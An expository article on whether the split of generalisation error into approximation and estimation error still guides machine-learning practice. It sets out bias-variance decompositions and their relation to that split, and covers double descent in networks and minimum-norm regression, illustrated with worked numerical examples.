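# Whether the split of generalisation error into approximation and sampling error still guides machine-learning practice

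## The learning problem and the split of its error into two parts

Generalisation error is the error that a trained model makes on data it has not seen. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules learned from examples carry over to new cases, usually splits this error into two parts. The approximation error comes from the model class, the set of functions that a given architecture can express. If nothing in that set is close to the truth, no amount of data will help. The estimation error, or sampling error, arises because a finite sample can lead the learner to the wrong member of the class. On the traditional view, a larger class lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error, so the modeller should pick the size that balances the two.

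That advice took shape when models usually had fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples. Many neural networks now have far more. Petersen and Zech (2025), in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, observe that deep learning often works well with models larger than those chosen by balancing the two errors. They add that the balance is based on upper bounds, which cannot show that larger models must fail. Whether the split still guides practice therefore depends a good deal on how one interprets it.

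### The learning problem

Suppose an engineer wants to predict a car's braking distance from its speed. Both are scaled so that speed x runs from 0 to 1 and the average distance at speed x is x². Individual readings y scatter around that average with variance 0.01, because road surfaces and instruments vary. The engineer does not know the x² law and must build a function that predicts y from x using only M recorded stops, at speeds chosen uniformly at random. This is supervised regression, in which a sample of input-label pairs is used to learn to predict a numerical label y from an input x. The number of input variables, d, is 1 here. Niyogi and Girosi (1994), in *On the Relationship Between Generalization Error, Hypothesis Complexity, and Sample Complexity*, use the example of predicting the torque at a joint of a robot arm, where d is larger because the inputs are the positions, velocities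 and accelerations of the joints.

A loss function puts a price on each wrong prediction. Squared loss charges (p(x) − y)² when the predictor p meets the pair (x, y), and the risk R(p) is the average charge over new pairs. The target function f gives the average label at each input, so in the example f(x) = x². Cucker and Smale (2001), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Learning*, prove that for every predictor p

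R(p) = average of (p(x) − f(x))² + noise,

where the noise term is the average scatter of the labels around f. The proof takes one line. Write p(x) − y as (p(x) − f(x)) + (f(x) − y) and square it; the cross term vanishes, because f(x) − y averages to zero at every x. It follows that f is the best possible predictor, and that even f has a risk of 0.01 in the braking example. What a learner can hope to reduce is the excess risk, R(p) − R(f), which under squared loss is the mean squared distance from p to the target.

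The engineer cannot compute R because she does not know the distribution it depends on, but she can compute the empirical risk, the average loss on her M examples. Minimising this over all functions would be hopeless, because infinitely many functions pass through every data point and so have zero empirical risk. She therefore restricts the search to a model class, such as straight lines, and picks the member with the lowest empirical risk, called the empirical risk minimiser, h.

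### An identity that holds for any loss

Let g be the best function in the class, the one with the lowest true risk. The engineer cannot find g either, but it exists on paper. Add and subtract its risk:

R(h) − R(f) = [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R(f)].

The left side is the excess risk. The first bracket on the right is the estimation error and the second is the approximation error. Girosi's MIT lecture slides, *Approximation Error and Approximation Theory*, and MLweb's online textbook page, *Estimation versus approximation error*, give the same equation for a general loss function. The step does not rely on squared loss, so for another loss R(f) becomes the lowest risk that any predictor can reach. If the class has no best member, R(g) becomes the infimum of the risk over the class. The equation holds for any function h in the class, not only the empirical risk minimiser.

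The braking example is simple enough to work out. With M = 100, and to leading order in 1/M, polynomial classes of growing size give these errors, averaged over samples:

| Model class | Best function in it | Approximation error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 1/3 | 0.0889 | 0.0010 |
| Straight lines | x − 1/6 | 0.0056 | 0.00034 |
| Quadratics | x² | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Cubics | x² | 0 | 0.0004 |

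From quadratics onwards, the errors in the table follow the traditional pattern. The approximation error cannot fall any further, and each extra coefficient adds about 0.0001 to the estimation error. But moving from constants to lines lowers both errors. A constant cannot capture the rise of braking distance with speed, so when we fit a constant, that rise acts as extra noise and makes the best constant harder to estimate. This is consistent with the identity, which specifies what the two errors add up to but does not require one to rise when the other falls.

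### The classical rule for model size

To get advice out of the identity, theorists need to know how fast each error changes with the number of parameters N.

The approximation error depends on how smooth the target is and how many inputs it has. Girosi's slides show this using Fourier series, which build a function from waves of increasing frequency. If the target f has one input and s derivatives of finite average square, then the sum of k^(2s)·c_k² over its Fourier coefficients c_k is finite. If we keep only the first N waves, the squared error is the sum of the dropped c_k², which is at most a constant times N^(−2s) because every dropped k exceeds N. With d inputs, covering all frequencies up to ℓ in every direction takes about ℓ^d coefficients. The squared error is still of order ℓ^(−2s), but with N coefficients ℓ is only about N^(1/d), so the squared error falls like N^(−2s/d).

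If we treat each coefficient as an average over M noisy labels, its squared error is of order 1/M, and the N coefficients together contribute about N/M to the estimation error.

Now set the two equal. N^(−2s/d) = N/M gives

N ≈ M^(d/(2s+d)), with an error of about M^(−2s/(2s+d)).

*Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) states the rule more generally. If the approximation error falls like N^(−τ) for some positive τ, the best N is of order M^(1/(1+τ)); the case above has τ = 2s/d. For any such τ, the recommended number of parameters stays below the number of examples.

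Take M = 100,000 examples and a target with s = 2, and set all constants to 1. With one input the rule gives N = 10 and an error of 0.0001. With ten inputs it gives N of about 3,700 and an error of about 0.04. The same data buy an answer several hundred times worse, from a model several hundred times larger. The errors on either side of the balance look like this:

| N | Approximation error, d = 1 | Approximation error, d = 10 | Estimation error, N/M |
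|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.00000001 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| 3,700 | negligible | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 100,000 | negligible | 0.01 | 1 |

These figures, including N = 3,700, are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The total error where the two parts are equal is twice the figure quoted. For ten inputs, the total is lowest closer to N = 1,900, but it only falls from 0.075 to 0.068 because the curve is fairly flat around its minimum.

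The N/M rate for the estimation error deserves more suspicion, because the usual general proof gives a weaker bound. For any fixed function, the law of large numbers brings the empirical risk close to the true risk as M grows. But the engineer chose h because it had a low empirical risk on this particular sample, so the proof instead bounds the largest gap between empirical and true risk over the whole class. Since the empirical risk of h is no higher than that of g, the estimation error is at most twice that largest gap. For networks with N parameters, Petersen and Zech bound the gap by roughly the square root of N/M, ignoring logarithms and the effect of depth. Huang and colleagues point out that proving the N/M rate takes finer tools.

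Replacing N/M with the square root in the ten-input example lowers the recommended size from 3,700 parameters to about 600, with an error bound of about 0.08. The recommendation changes because the proof is different, even though the target and the data are the same. Any rule that balances two upper bounds depends on how loose those bounds are.

The error rate is better established than the model size that goes with it. Between 1980 and 1986, Ibragimov and Hasminskii, Pinsker, Stone and Nussbaum established M^(−2s/(2s+d)) as the minimax rate, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster one for every target of smoothness s. This rate remains the benchmark. *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (2026) proves that least-squares fitting over suitable neural networks attains exactly this rate, without the logarithmic factor that often weakens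 such results. The theorem also allows different combinations of network width and weight magnitude to reach the same guarantee, so even in the classical theory the rate does not necessarily determine the model size.

The rule is also hard to apply because it requires s, which the engineer does not know. Niyogi and Girosi suggest using theory to pick a starting size before looking at the data, then refining it by structural risk minimisation. This method, due to Vladimir Vapnik, balances the fit to the sample against the complexity of the class.

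### Where the split came from

Research on the two parts of the error developed separately. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded the statistical part with their theory of uniform convergence, which gives the conditions under which the largest gap between empirical and true risk shrinks to zero. Approximation theorists studied how well networks of growing size could approximate a given function, assuming unlimited data. Barron (1994) combined the two parts in a single bound for networks with one hidden layer in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*. Girosi writes that, as far as he knows, Barron was the first to spell out the decomposition clearly.

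Barron considered targets for which a Fourier quantity, C, is finite. For a network with n hidden units, each carrying about d parameters, trained on M examples, he bounded the error by the sum of an approximation term of order C²/n and an estimation term of order (nd/M)·log M. The best n is then about C·(M/(d log M))^(1/2), and the error falls roughly like M^(−1/2) whatever the dimension, although C can itself grow exponentially with d. For the case where C is unknown, Barron added a complexity penalty to the training objective and chose n from the data. His search could stop at n = M/d, following what he called the statistical rule that there should be fewer parameters than examples, and he remarked that the best n is typically much smaller.

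Cucker and Smale later recast the theory for mathematicians. They measured the size of a class by the radius of a ball of functions rather than by its number of parameters. They proved that, for a fixed sample size and confidence level, exactly one radius minimises their bound on the total error.

### The same words for different errors

These works use "bias" and "variance" in different senses. Barron calls approximation error "bias" and estimation error "variance", as do Cucker and Smale. Statisticians normally use the two words for the average error of a prediction over many training sets and its spread around that average. Some approximation theorists use "variance" for the noise in the labels, the 0.01 that no predictor can remove. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap, 2026) does this while calling the approximation error "bias". *An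 analysis of training and generalization errors in shallow and deep networks* (Mhaskar and Poggio, 2018) lists variance in this sense alongside approximation error and sampling error. A reader who took this "variance" for estimation error would wrongly conclude that more data cannot reduce estimation error.

The meaning of "approximation error" also varies. Cucker and Smale include the noise in theirs, so in the braking example a class that contains the target would still have an approximation error of 0.01. The meaning of "generalisation error" varies even more. Girosi notes that people use it for both the risk and the excess risk, while Petersen and Zech use it for the largest gap between empirical and true risk.

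### Three senses in which the split might guide practice

People who say that the split guides machine learning, or that it no longer does, may have any of three things in mind.

- **The identity.** Excess risk equals estimation error plus approximation error. This is arithmetic, and no experiment could overturn it. It can still be useful, in the way that a balance sheet is useful, if knowing which entry is large tells the modeller whether to collect data or change the architecture.
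- **The trade-off.** As the model grows, approximation error falls and estimation error rises. This is a claim about how actual model classes and training methods behave. It can hold over one range of sizes and fail over another, as the step from constants to lines showed.
- **The sizing rule.** Choose N where the two errors balance, which for targets of smoothness s means about M^(d/(2s+d)) parameters. This needs the trade-off, and on top of it needs bounds tight enough to put the balance in the right place.

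Each claim is stronger than the one before, so evidence against the sizing rule may not refute the others. A network that predicts well with more parameters than examples breaks the rule but cannot disprove the identity. Whether it also refutes the trade-off depends on how the estimation error behaves at that size. The N/M bound cannot settle this, because it does not shrink to zero as the data grow while N exceeds M.

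## How bias and variance differ from approximation and estimation error

Barron called approximation error "bias" and estimation error "variance", and these names have lasted. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, found them used this way in recent conference papers, a popular online textbook and university lecture slides. This usage can mislead, because bias and variance do not in general equal approximation and estimation error.

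Confusing the two pairs matters because bias and variance are much easier to measure. Computing a network's approximation error requires the best function in its class, which nobody knows how to find. But retraining the model many times on simulated data is enough to estimate its bias and variance. People can then mistake a low bias for proof that the model class is rich enough.

### Averaging over training sets

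Approximation and estimation errors describe one function learned from one sample. In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) instead considered a learning method's average performance over all possible training sets of a fixed size M.

Let p be the function that training returns from a particular sample, and let m(x) be the average of p(x) over all possible samples. Then at every input x

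average of (p(x) − f(x))² = (m(x) − f(x))² + average of (p(x) − m(x))²,

where the averages run over training sets. The proof again squares a sum, here (p − m) + (m − f), whose cross term vanishes because p − m averages to zero. If we now average over inputs as well, the first term on the right becomes the bias and the second becomes the variance. (Many texts call the first term "squared bias".) Adding the label noise gives the expected risk.

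Geman and colleagues illustrate the decomposition with two extreme learners, which can be applied to the braking example. If the engineer fixes her test speeds in advance and draws a curve through every recorded point, her prediction at each of those speeds is the label she recorded. That label is right on average, so the bias there is zero and the variance is the full noise of 0.01. If she ignores the data and always predicts 0.5, the variance is zero and the bias is about 0.117.

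The model class does not appear in these definitions. The average predictor m depends on the sample size and the training algorithm, so collecting more data can change the bias but not the approximation error.

Some researchers average over something other than training sets. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of language models into bias and variance without retraining the models. It puts each question to one fixed model at least 30 times and averages over the randomness in the answers and, for some tests, in the examples included in the prompt. This suits the paper's aim of finding out whether models fail consistently or erratically. But if a model has learned a mistake from an unlucky training sample and repeats it every time, this method counts the mistake as bias, even though it contributes to variance as Geman and colleagues define it.

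### How the two decompositions fit together

Brown and Ali worked out the exact relation. Recall that f is the target, g is the best function in the class and h is the empirical risk minimiser. Since excess risk under squared loss is the mean squared distance from f, R(m) − R(f) is the bias. Now add and subtract R(g):

bias = [R(g) − R(f)] + [R(m) − R(g)].

The first bracket is the approximation error. The second, which Brown and Ali call the estimation bias, compares the average predictor with the best function in the class.

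For the variance, start from the excess risk of p averaged over training sets, which equals bias plus variance. Subtracting the bias, R(m) − R(f), leaves the average of R(p) − R(m). Now add and subtract R(h):

variance = average of [R(p) − R(h)] + average of [R(h) − R(m)].

The first bracket is the optimisation error, the added risk when training does not reach the best fit to the sample. The second is the estimation variance.

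The estimation error, averaged over training sets, is the estimation bias plus the estimation variance, so it contributes to both bias and variance. More data can therefore lower the bias, and a better optimiser can lower the variance.

Geman and colleagues wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance", and they expected variance to rise with the number of hidden units in a network. In their own experiments on handwritten digits, it fell over roughly the last two-thirds of the range. They attributed this to optimisation, citing convergence problems and their decision to stop training early. In *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, Neal (2019) replied that the decomposition does not imply a trade-off, and measured networks in which both bias and variance fell as width increased. Neal is right about what the decomposition implies, though the explanation that Geman and colleagues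 gave for their results is possible, because incomplete training can affect the variance.

### When the average predictor lies outside the class

The estimation bias, R(m) − R(g), can be negative. No function in the class has a lower risk than g, but m is an average of functions in the class and may lie outside it.

Brown and Ali illustrate this with regression stumps, which are decision trees with a single split. A stump predicts one value below the split and another above it. Here are their two stumps and the average of the two:

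| Input x | Stump 1 | Stump 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 6.55 |
| 1.6 to 2.1 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 2.1 and above | 9.0 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

The average has two steps, so no single stump can represent it. In Brown and Ali's illustration, the average fits the data better than any stump.

Suppose the target is this average, x is uniform between 0 and 3, and the best fit to the sample is Stump 1 half the time and Stump 2 otherwise. The average predictor then equals the target, so the bias is zero. But the best single stump, which splits at 1.6 and predicts 6.55 below and 8.9 above, has a mean squared error of 0.21, so the approximation error is 0.21 and the estimation bias is −0.21.

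This cancellation comes with estimation variance. The estimation bias and the estimation variance add up to the average estimation error, which cannot be negative, so an estimation bias of −0.21 means the estimation variance must be at least 0.21. In this example it is about 0.32. The engineer could remove this variance by averaging many stumps trained on separate samples, but the resulting model would no longer be a stump.

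The same can happen with neural networks of a fixed size, because representing the average of two networks with n hidden units each generally requires 2n hidden units.

Brown and Ali also looked for the effect in trained models. Their target was x + 5 sin(2x) for x between 0 and 15, with noise of standard deviation 3, and they fitted regression trees to 1,000 training sets of 100 points each. As the trees grew deeper, the bias fell, reaching zero after a depth of 6. The measured approximation error stayed positive, but a negative estimation bias cancelled it. They got similar results with nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the average label of the k closest training points and becomes more flexible as k shrinks.

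The size of the approximation error in the tree experiment is doubtful, though. Brown and Ali defined the class as the 1,000 trees they had trained, all of which had fitted some noise. The usual definition would include every tree of the given depth. A tree of depth 6 can divide the input range into 64 equal intervals, and with the right value on each, its mean squared error would be only about 0.23, compared with a noise variance of 9. The true approximation error is still positive, because a step function cannot match a smooth curve exactly, but it is smaller than they measured. The estimation bias is therefore less negative by the same amount. The stump example does not have this problem, because one can find the best member of its class exactly.

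### Why ordinary least squares hides the difference

In linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares, the two decompositions give the same numbers if the fitted coefficients average out to the best coefficients. An average of linear functions is linear, so m stays in the class and the estimation bias cannot be negative. Least squares finds the exact minimum of the empirical risk, so the optimisation error is zero. Under the condition on the coefficients, m equals g and the estimation bias is also zero. Bias then equals approximation error, and variance equals average estimation error.

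Brown and Ali justify the condition on the coefficients by saying that least squares is unbiased. This is exactly true if the target is linear. If the target is nonlinear and the inputs are random, the average fit can differ slightly from the best linear fit, though the difference shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

Bias is also harder to define when the inputs are random. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, prove that the bias and variance of least squares are each at least as large when predicting at new random inputs as at the training inputs. But they define bias by holding the training inputs fixed and averaging only over the labels.

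For straight lines fitted to 100 braking records, the estimation error was 0.00034. About 0.0002 of this came from scatter in the labels and 0.00014 from which speeds the engineer happened to record. Geman and colleagues would count the whole estimation error as variance, while Rosset and Tibshirani would count the 0.00014 as bias.

The two decompositions also stop agreeing when the engineer adds a penalty on large coefficients, as in ridge regression. The penalty pulls the average fit away from the best linear function, which creates a positive estimation bias. She could then measure a substantial bias even if her class contained the target.

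### Which losses have a bias and a variance

Unlike the split into approximation and estimation error, the split into bias and variance does not work for every loss. It does extend beyond squared loss to the Bregman divergences. To construct one, take a curve that bends upwards everywhere, draw its tangent at the prediction q, and measure the gap between the curve and the tangent at the label y. For the curve y² the gap is

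y² − q² − 2q(y − q) = (y − q)²,

which is squared loss. Another choice of curve gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, only by an amount that does not depend on the prediction.

David Pfau derived the general decomposition in a 2013 note, *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025). Its central prediction m can differ from the ordinary average. For cross-entropy, m is the geometric mean of the predicted probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. With m redefined to suit each divergence, Brown and Ali's theorem holds for every Bregman divergence.

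When Brown and Ali wrote, nobody knew exactly which losses allow such a decomposition. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, answers the question for continuous, nonnegative losses that are zero only when the prediction equals the label. He requires that noise, bias and variance add up to the expected loss, and that the variance not depend on the labels. The only losses that qualify are Bregman divergences and those that an invertible change of variables turns into a Bregman divergence. This result rules out absolute error, and he concludes that 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, cannot have such a decomposition either.

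Under 0/1 loss, bias and variance don't always add up to the expected loss. Suppose that, for a given input, a classifier predicts A when trained on 60% of the possible training sets and B when trained on the other 40%. Its central prediction is the most common one, A, and its variance is 0.4, the share of predictions that differ from A. If the true class is A, the bias is 0 and the expected loss is 0.4, which equals the sum of bias and variance. If the true class is B, the bias is 1 and the variance is still 0.4, but the expected loss is only 0.6. Variance reduces the loss in this second case because every prediction that differs from the central one is correct.

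One can still define the effect of variance as the average of R(p) − R(m), as the statistician Gareth James proposed in 2003. In the example, this is 0.4 when the true class is A and −0.4 when it is B. Brown and Ali show that their relation also holds for these effects, for any loss with a central prediction. But a "variance" defined this way depends on the labels and can be negative.

### What a measured bias says about the model class

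*Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), a study of models that predict the energies of arrangements of atoms, gives the usual advice to reduce variance with more data and bias with a better model class. Brown and Ali's theorem shows why this can fail. High bias may come from regularisation (any device, such as a penalty on large weights, that restrains the fit), in which case a larger class may not help. Bias can also be low even when the class is too limited, as with the stumps. An engineer can better judge whether a class is rich enough by training it on more and more data and seeing where the error levels off. If training finds good fits, the remaining error is noise plus approximation error.

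Bias also causes problems for methods that estimate how reliable a prediction is. These methods usually separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the labels, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the target and could be reduced with more knowledge. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that common methods miss the part of epistemic uncertainty caused by bias, whether from approximation error or estimation bias.

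The main example is the deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each network predicts a mean and a noise level, and the amount by which the means differ is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This estimate misses any mistake that all the networks share. Worse, each network learns its noise level from its own errors. If the networks all miss the target by 0.5 in a region without noise, they will tend to predict a noise variance of about 0.25 there.

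Jiménez and colleagues tested this on a one-dimensional problem whose target oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and varies smoothly with a lot of noise on the right. The regularised ensemble failed to recover the target on the left, yet its estimate of epistemic uncertainty there was low, and its errors were counted as noise.

The ensemble also missed part of the variance because its members share one training set, so differences between their predictions do not show how the predictions would change with a different sample. To measure that, Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 resampled datasets, with 10 random starts for each, and found more variation than the ensemble had shown.

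They recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge. With only one noisy label per input, however, a large error on held-out data could come from either bias or noise. Repeated measurements at the same input would help to separate them. The atomistic models avoid this problem because their labels come from a deterministic calculation and contain no noise, so any error must come from bias or variance.

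## Models large enough to fit their training data exactly

A network with far more parameters than examples can usually interpolate, or fit every training example exactly, including the noise. Many such networks still predict well, although on the traditional view their estimation error should be large and their predictions poor. Between 2016 and 2020, several groups measured how well models predict as they grow to this size and beyond. Their results contradict the trade-off as a general claim, and linear regression is enough to show why.

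### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, and gave every image a random label. They then trained standard networks on the result without changing any training settings. Without regularisation, the networks reached these accuracies, in per cent:

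| Network | Parameters | Real labels: training | Real labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly and inevitably did no better than chance on new images. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network still fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Regularisation helped with real labels but did not explain the good results. Random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised the small Inception network's accuracy on new images from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet the gain was larger, from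 59.8% to 77.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and only 2M + d weights can fit any labels on M distinct inputs in d dimensions. The proof projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, then places the kink of one hidden unit just before each point. Each unit outputs zero to the left of its kink, so one can work from left to right, setting each unit's output weight to match the next label without changing the network's output at earlier points.

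This makes the usual bound on estimation error useless for such networks, because in a class that can fit any labels, the largest gap between empirical and true risk is about as large as the loss allows. Assuming that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the class does not save the bound. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if training could reach only simple functions, it would have failed to fit the random labels in the experiment.

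When a network puts full confidence in one class, its estimation error is much larger with random labels than with real ones. The comparison uses squared loss on the ten outputs, with a label of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. When labels are random, the best possible prediction is 0.1 for every class. The networks can express that, so the approximation error is zero. A fully confident network that is right a tenth of the time has an excess risk of 0.9, all of it estimation error. With real labels, the small Inception network was wrong on 14.25% of test images, so at full confidence its total risk would be about 0.29, and its estimation error could be no larger. N and M are the same in both cases, so no formula in N and M alone can give the estimation error, and N/M, which is 33 here, is far off for both.

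### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured test error across a range of model sizes. Their simplest model adds up N random waves and learns only the coefficients. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Once N exceeds 10,000, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and the researchers chose the minimum-norm solution, the one whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum.

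Up to N = 10,000, the test error followed the classical U-shape. It peaked at the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and at that size the model had no predictive ability. Beyond the threshold, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent.

They found a similar curve for networks with one hidden layer trained on 4,000 digits. The peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units, because the network had to fit ten outputs for each digit. Below that size, they started each network from the weights of a smaller one, which made training more reliable. Without this step the curves were noisier, but the double descent was still visible. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists earlier work on the peak going back to 1989.

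Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the pattern in modern networks. In one experiment, they gave 15% of the images in CIFAR-10 random wrong labels, then trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, at widths up to its standard size, each for 4,000 passes through the data. The test error peaked where the network was just large enough to fit the training set. Without the wrong labels, the test error on CIFAR-10 only reached a plateau. Some other tasks, including the 100-class version of the dataset and German–English translation, showed a peak even without added noise. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of this work, the pattern appears when training uses neither early stopping nor regularisation.

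Nakkiran and colleagues proposed that the number of parameters matters less than a procedure's effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that it can fit with almost no training error. Longer training raises effective complexity, and when the labels were noisy, they observed test error fall a second time during training. More data can also move a model that fits its training set easily towards the point where it can only just do so, and where test error peaks. For some translation models, training on 4.5 times as many sentences gave a worse result.

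Their hypothesis is hard to use in advance, though. They acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the cut-off for "almost no training error" (they used 0.1) and do not fully understand what determines the width of the danger zone around the threshold.

### Minimum-norm linear regression

Linear regression shows the same peak, which can be calculated in this case. Suppose each example has p independent standard normal features, and the label is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance 1. The learner fits the weights to M examples by least squares, taking the minimum-norm solution if there are several. The model class contains the target for every p, so the approximation error is always zero. The excess risk is the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones.

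Take p below M first. Least squares is unbiased, so only noise matters. List the M values of one feature as a column. The noise in that feature's weight has variance 1/L², where L is the length of the part of the column that the other p − 1 columns cannot reproduce. This part has M − p + 1 dimensions, and for normal features the average of 1/L² is 1/(M − p − 1). Adding up the p weights gives

variance = p/(M − p − 1).

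When p exceeds M, examples and features swap roles, and the same argument gives

variance = M/(p − M − 1).

There is now a bias as well. M examples reveal the true weights only along the M directions that they span, and the minimum-norm solution sets the weights to zero in every other direction. If the true weights have squared length r², the examples capture a fraction M/p of it on average, which leaves

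bias = r²(1 − M/p).

*Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) credits Leo Breiman and David Freedman with the formula for risk below the threshold. Belkin, Hsu and Xu analyse a Gaussian model of this kind in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019). Zhao derives versions of the formulas for very large M and p in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). At p = 90, these give 9 instead of 10.

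The table below shows the results for M = 100 and r² = 1. The last column gives the result for the best possible ridge penalty, calculated with a large-sample formula.

| p | Variance | Bias | Excess risk | Excess risk with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | infinite | 0 | infinite | 0.62 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 | 0.64 |
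| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

The identity holds in every row, with zero approximation error and an estimation error equal to the whole excess risk. But the estimation error does not keep rising with p. Near the threshold, each column is almost a linear combination of the others, so L is tiny and a little noise in the labels produces huge weights. With many more features than examples, there are many exact fits, and the learner can choose one with small weights.

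In this example, the second descent still leaves the model with 1,000 features slightly worse than always predicting zero, which gives an excess risk of 1. The bias of 0.90 is estimation bias, since the class contains the target.

The formulas also reproduce the way extra data can make a model worse. With p = 90, going from 50 examples to 100 raises the excess risk from 1.7 to 10.

Nakkiran, Venkat, Kakade and Ma replied to such results in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020), and the last column of the table supports their argument. With a well-chosen penalty, the peak disappears and the estimation error rises steadily with p, as the trade-off implies. The peak comes from fitting without a penalty, so it is weak evidence about models that practitioners regularise well.

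### Growing the model while the target stays fixed

In the table above, the target gains a feature whenever the model does, but in practice the task stays the same while the modeller changes the network. Suppose instead that the target depends equally on 1,000 features, with r² = 4, and the model uses only p of them. The approximation error is then 4(1 − p/1,000). The missing features also act as extra noise in the labels, so the variance formulas must be multiplied by 1 plus the approximation error.

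With M = 100, the two ways of splitting the same excess risk give:

| p | Approximation error | Estimation error | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.96 | 0.56 | 3.96 | 0.56 | 4.52 |
| 50 | 3.80 | 4.90 | 3.80 | 4.90 | 8.70 |
| 90 | 3.64 | 46.4 | 3.64 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| 200 | 3.20 | 4.64 | 3.40 | 4.44 | 7.84 |
| 500 | 2.00 | 2.35 | 3.28 | 1.07 | 4.35 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.47 | 3.71 |

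(Bias and variance here average over the inputs as well as the labels, as Geman and colleagues do. The previous table held the inputs fixed, which gives a larger bias above the threshold and a smaller variance.)

The approximation error falls steadily as p grows. The estimation error climbs to a peak near p = 100, falls, and then rises again between 500 and 1,000. Setting the two errors equal below the threshold would select about 44 features and give an excess risk of 7.7, twice that of the largest model. Minimising their sum over models with fewer than 100 features would instead select no features and give an excess risk of 4, still slightly higher than the largest model's. Tuning a ridge penalty for each size would again remove the peak, but this time the error would fall steadily with p, from about 3.97 at 100 features to 3.69 at 1,000. Regularisation therefore does not always restore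 a reason to prefer a smaller model.

Measurements of real networks also match the last table. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) split the CIFAR-10 training set into halves and trained a 34-layer network on each. They repeated this for three random splits at every width, from an eighth of the standard width to four times it. As width increased, bias fell steadily, while variance rose and then fell. Bias was much larger than variance, so the total error kept declining. When they added label noise, the variance grew large enough to produce a double descent, which explains why the peak appears in some experiments and not others.

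In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) reported the measurements that Neal later used in his reply to Geman and colleagues. At each width, they trained 50 networks with one hidden layer, each on a resampled version of the training set. Bias and variance both fell as width increased, even with only 100 MNIST digits. These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, who point out that the rise and fall in variance is visible in some of Neal's own plots.

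Neal and colleagues then trained 100 networks at each width to separate two sources of variance. The variance due to random starting weights and other randomness in training shrank as networks widened. The variance due to the choice of training examples rose slowly and then levelled off. This second part is closer to the variance described by the classical theory, so its levelling off is stronger evidence against the trade-off than the fall in total variance.

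This evidence has limits. With 100 digits, bias fell steadily only after the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each width. The findings also concern only width. Yang and colleagues found that deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance, as in the old trade-off.

### When fitting the noise does little harm

Theorists call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, distinguish this from tempered overfitting, where fitting the noise clearly hurts predictions but leaves them roughly right, and catastrophic overfitting, where predictions are useless, as at the peak of double descent.

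Joining the dots in the braking example is a case of tempered overfitting. Between two neighbouring readings, the prediction is a weighted average of two noisy labels, and its variance is on average two-thirds of the noise variance. The excess risk is therefore about 0.0067, and more data will not bring it below two-thirds of the noise variance. A quadratic fitted to 100 records has an excess risk of about 0.0003.

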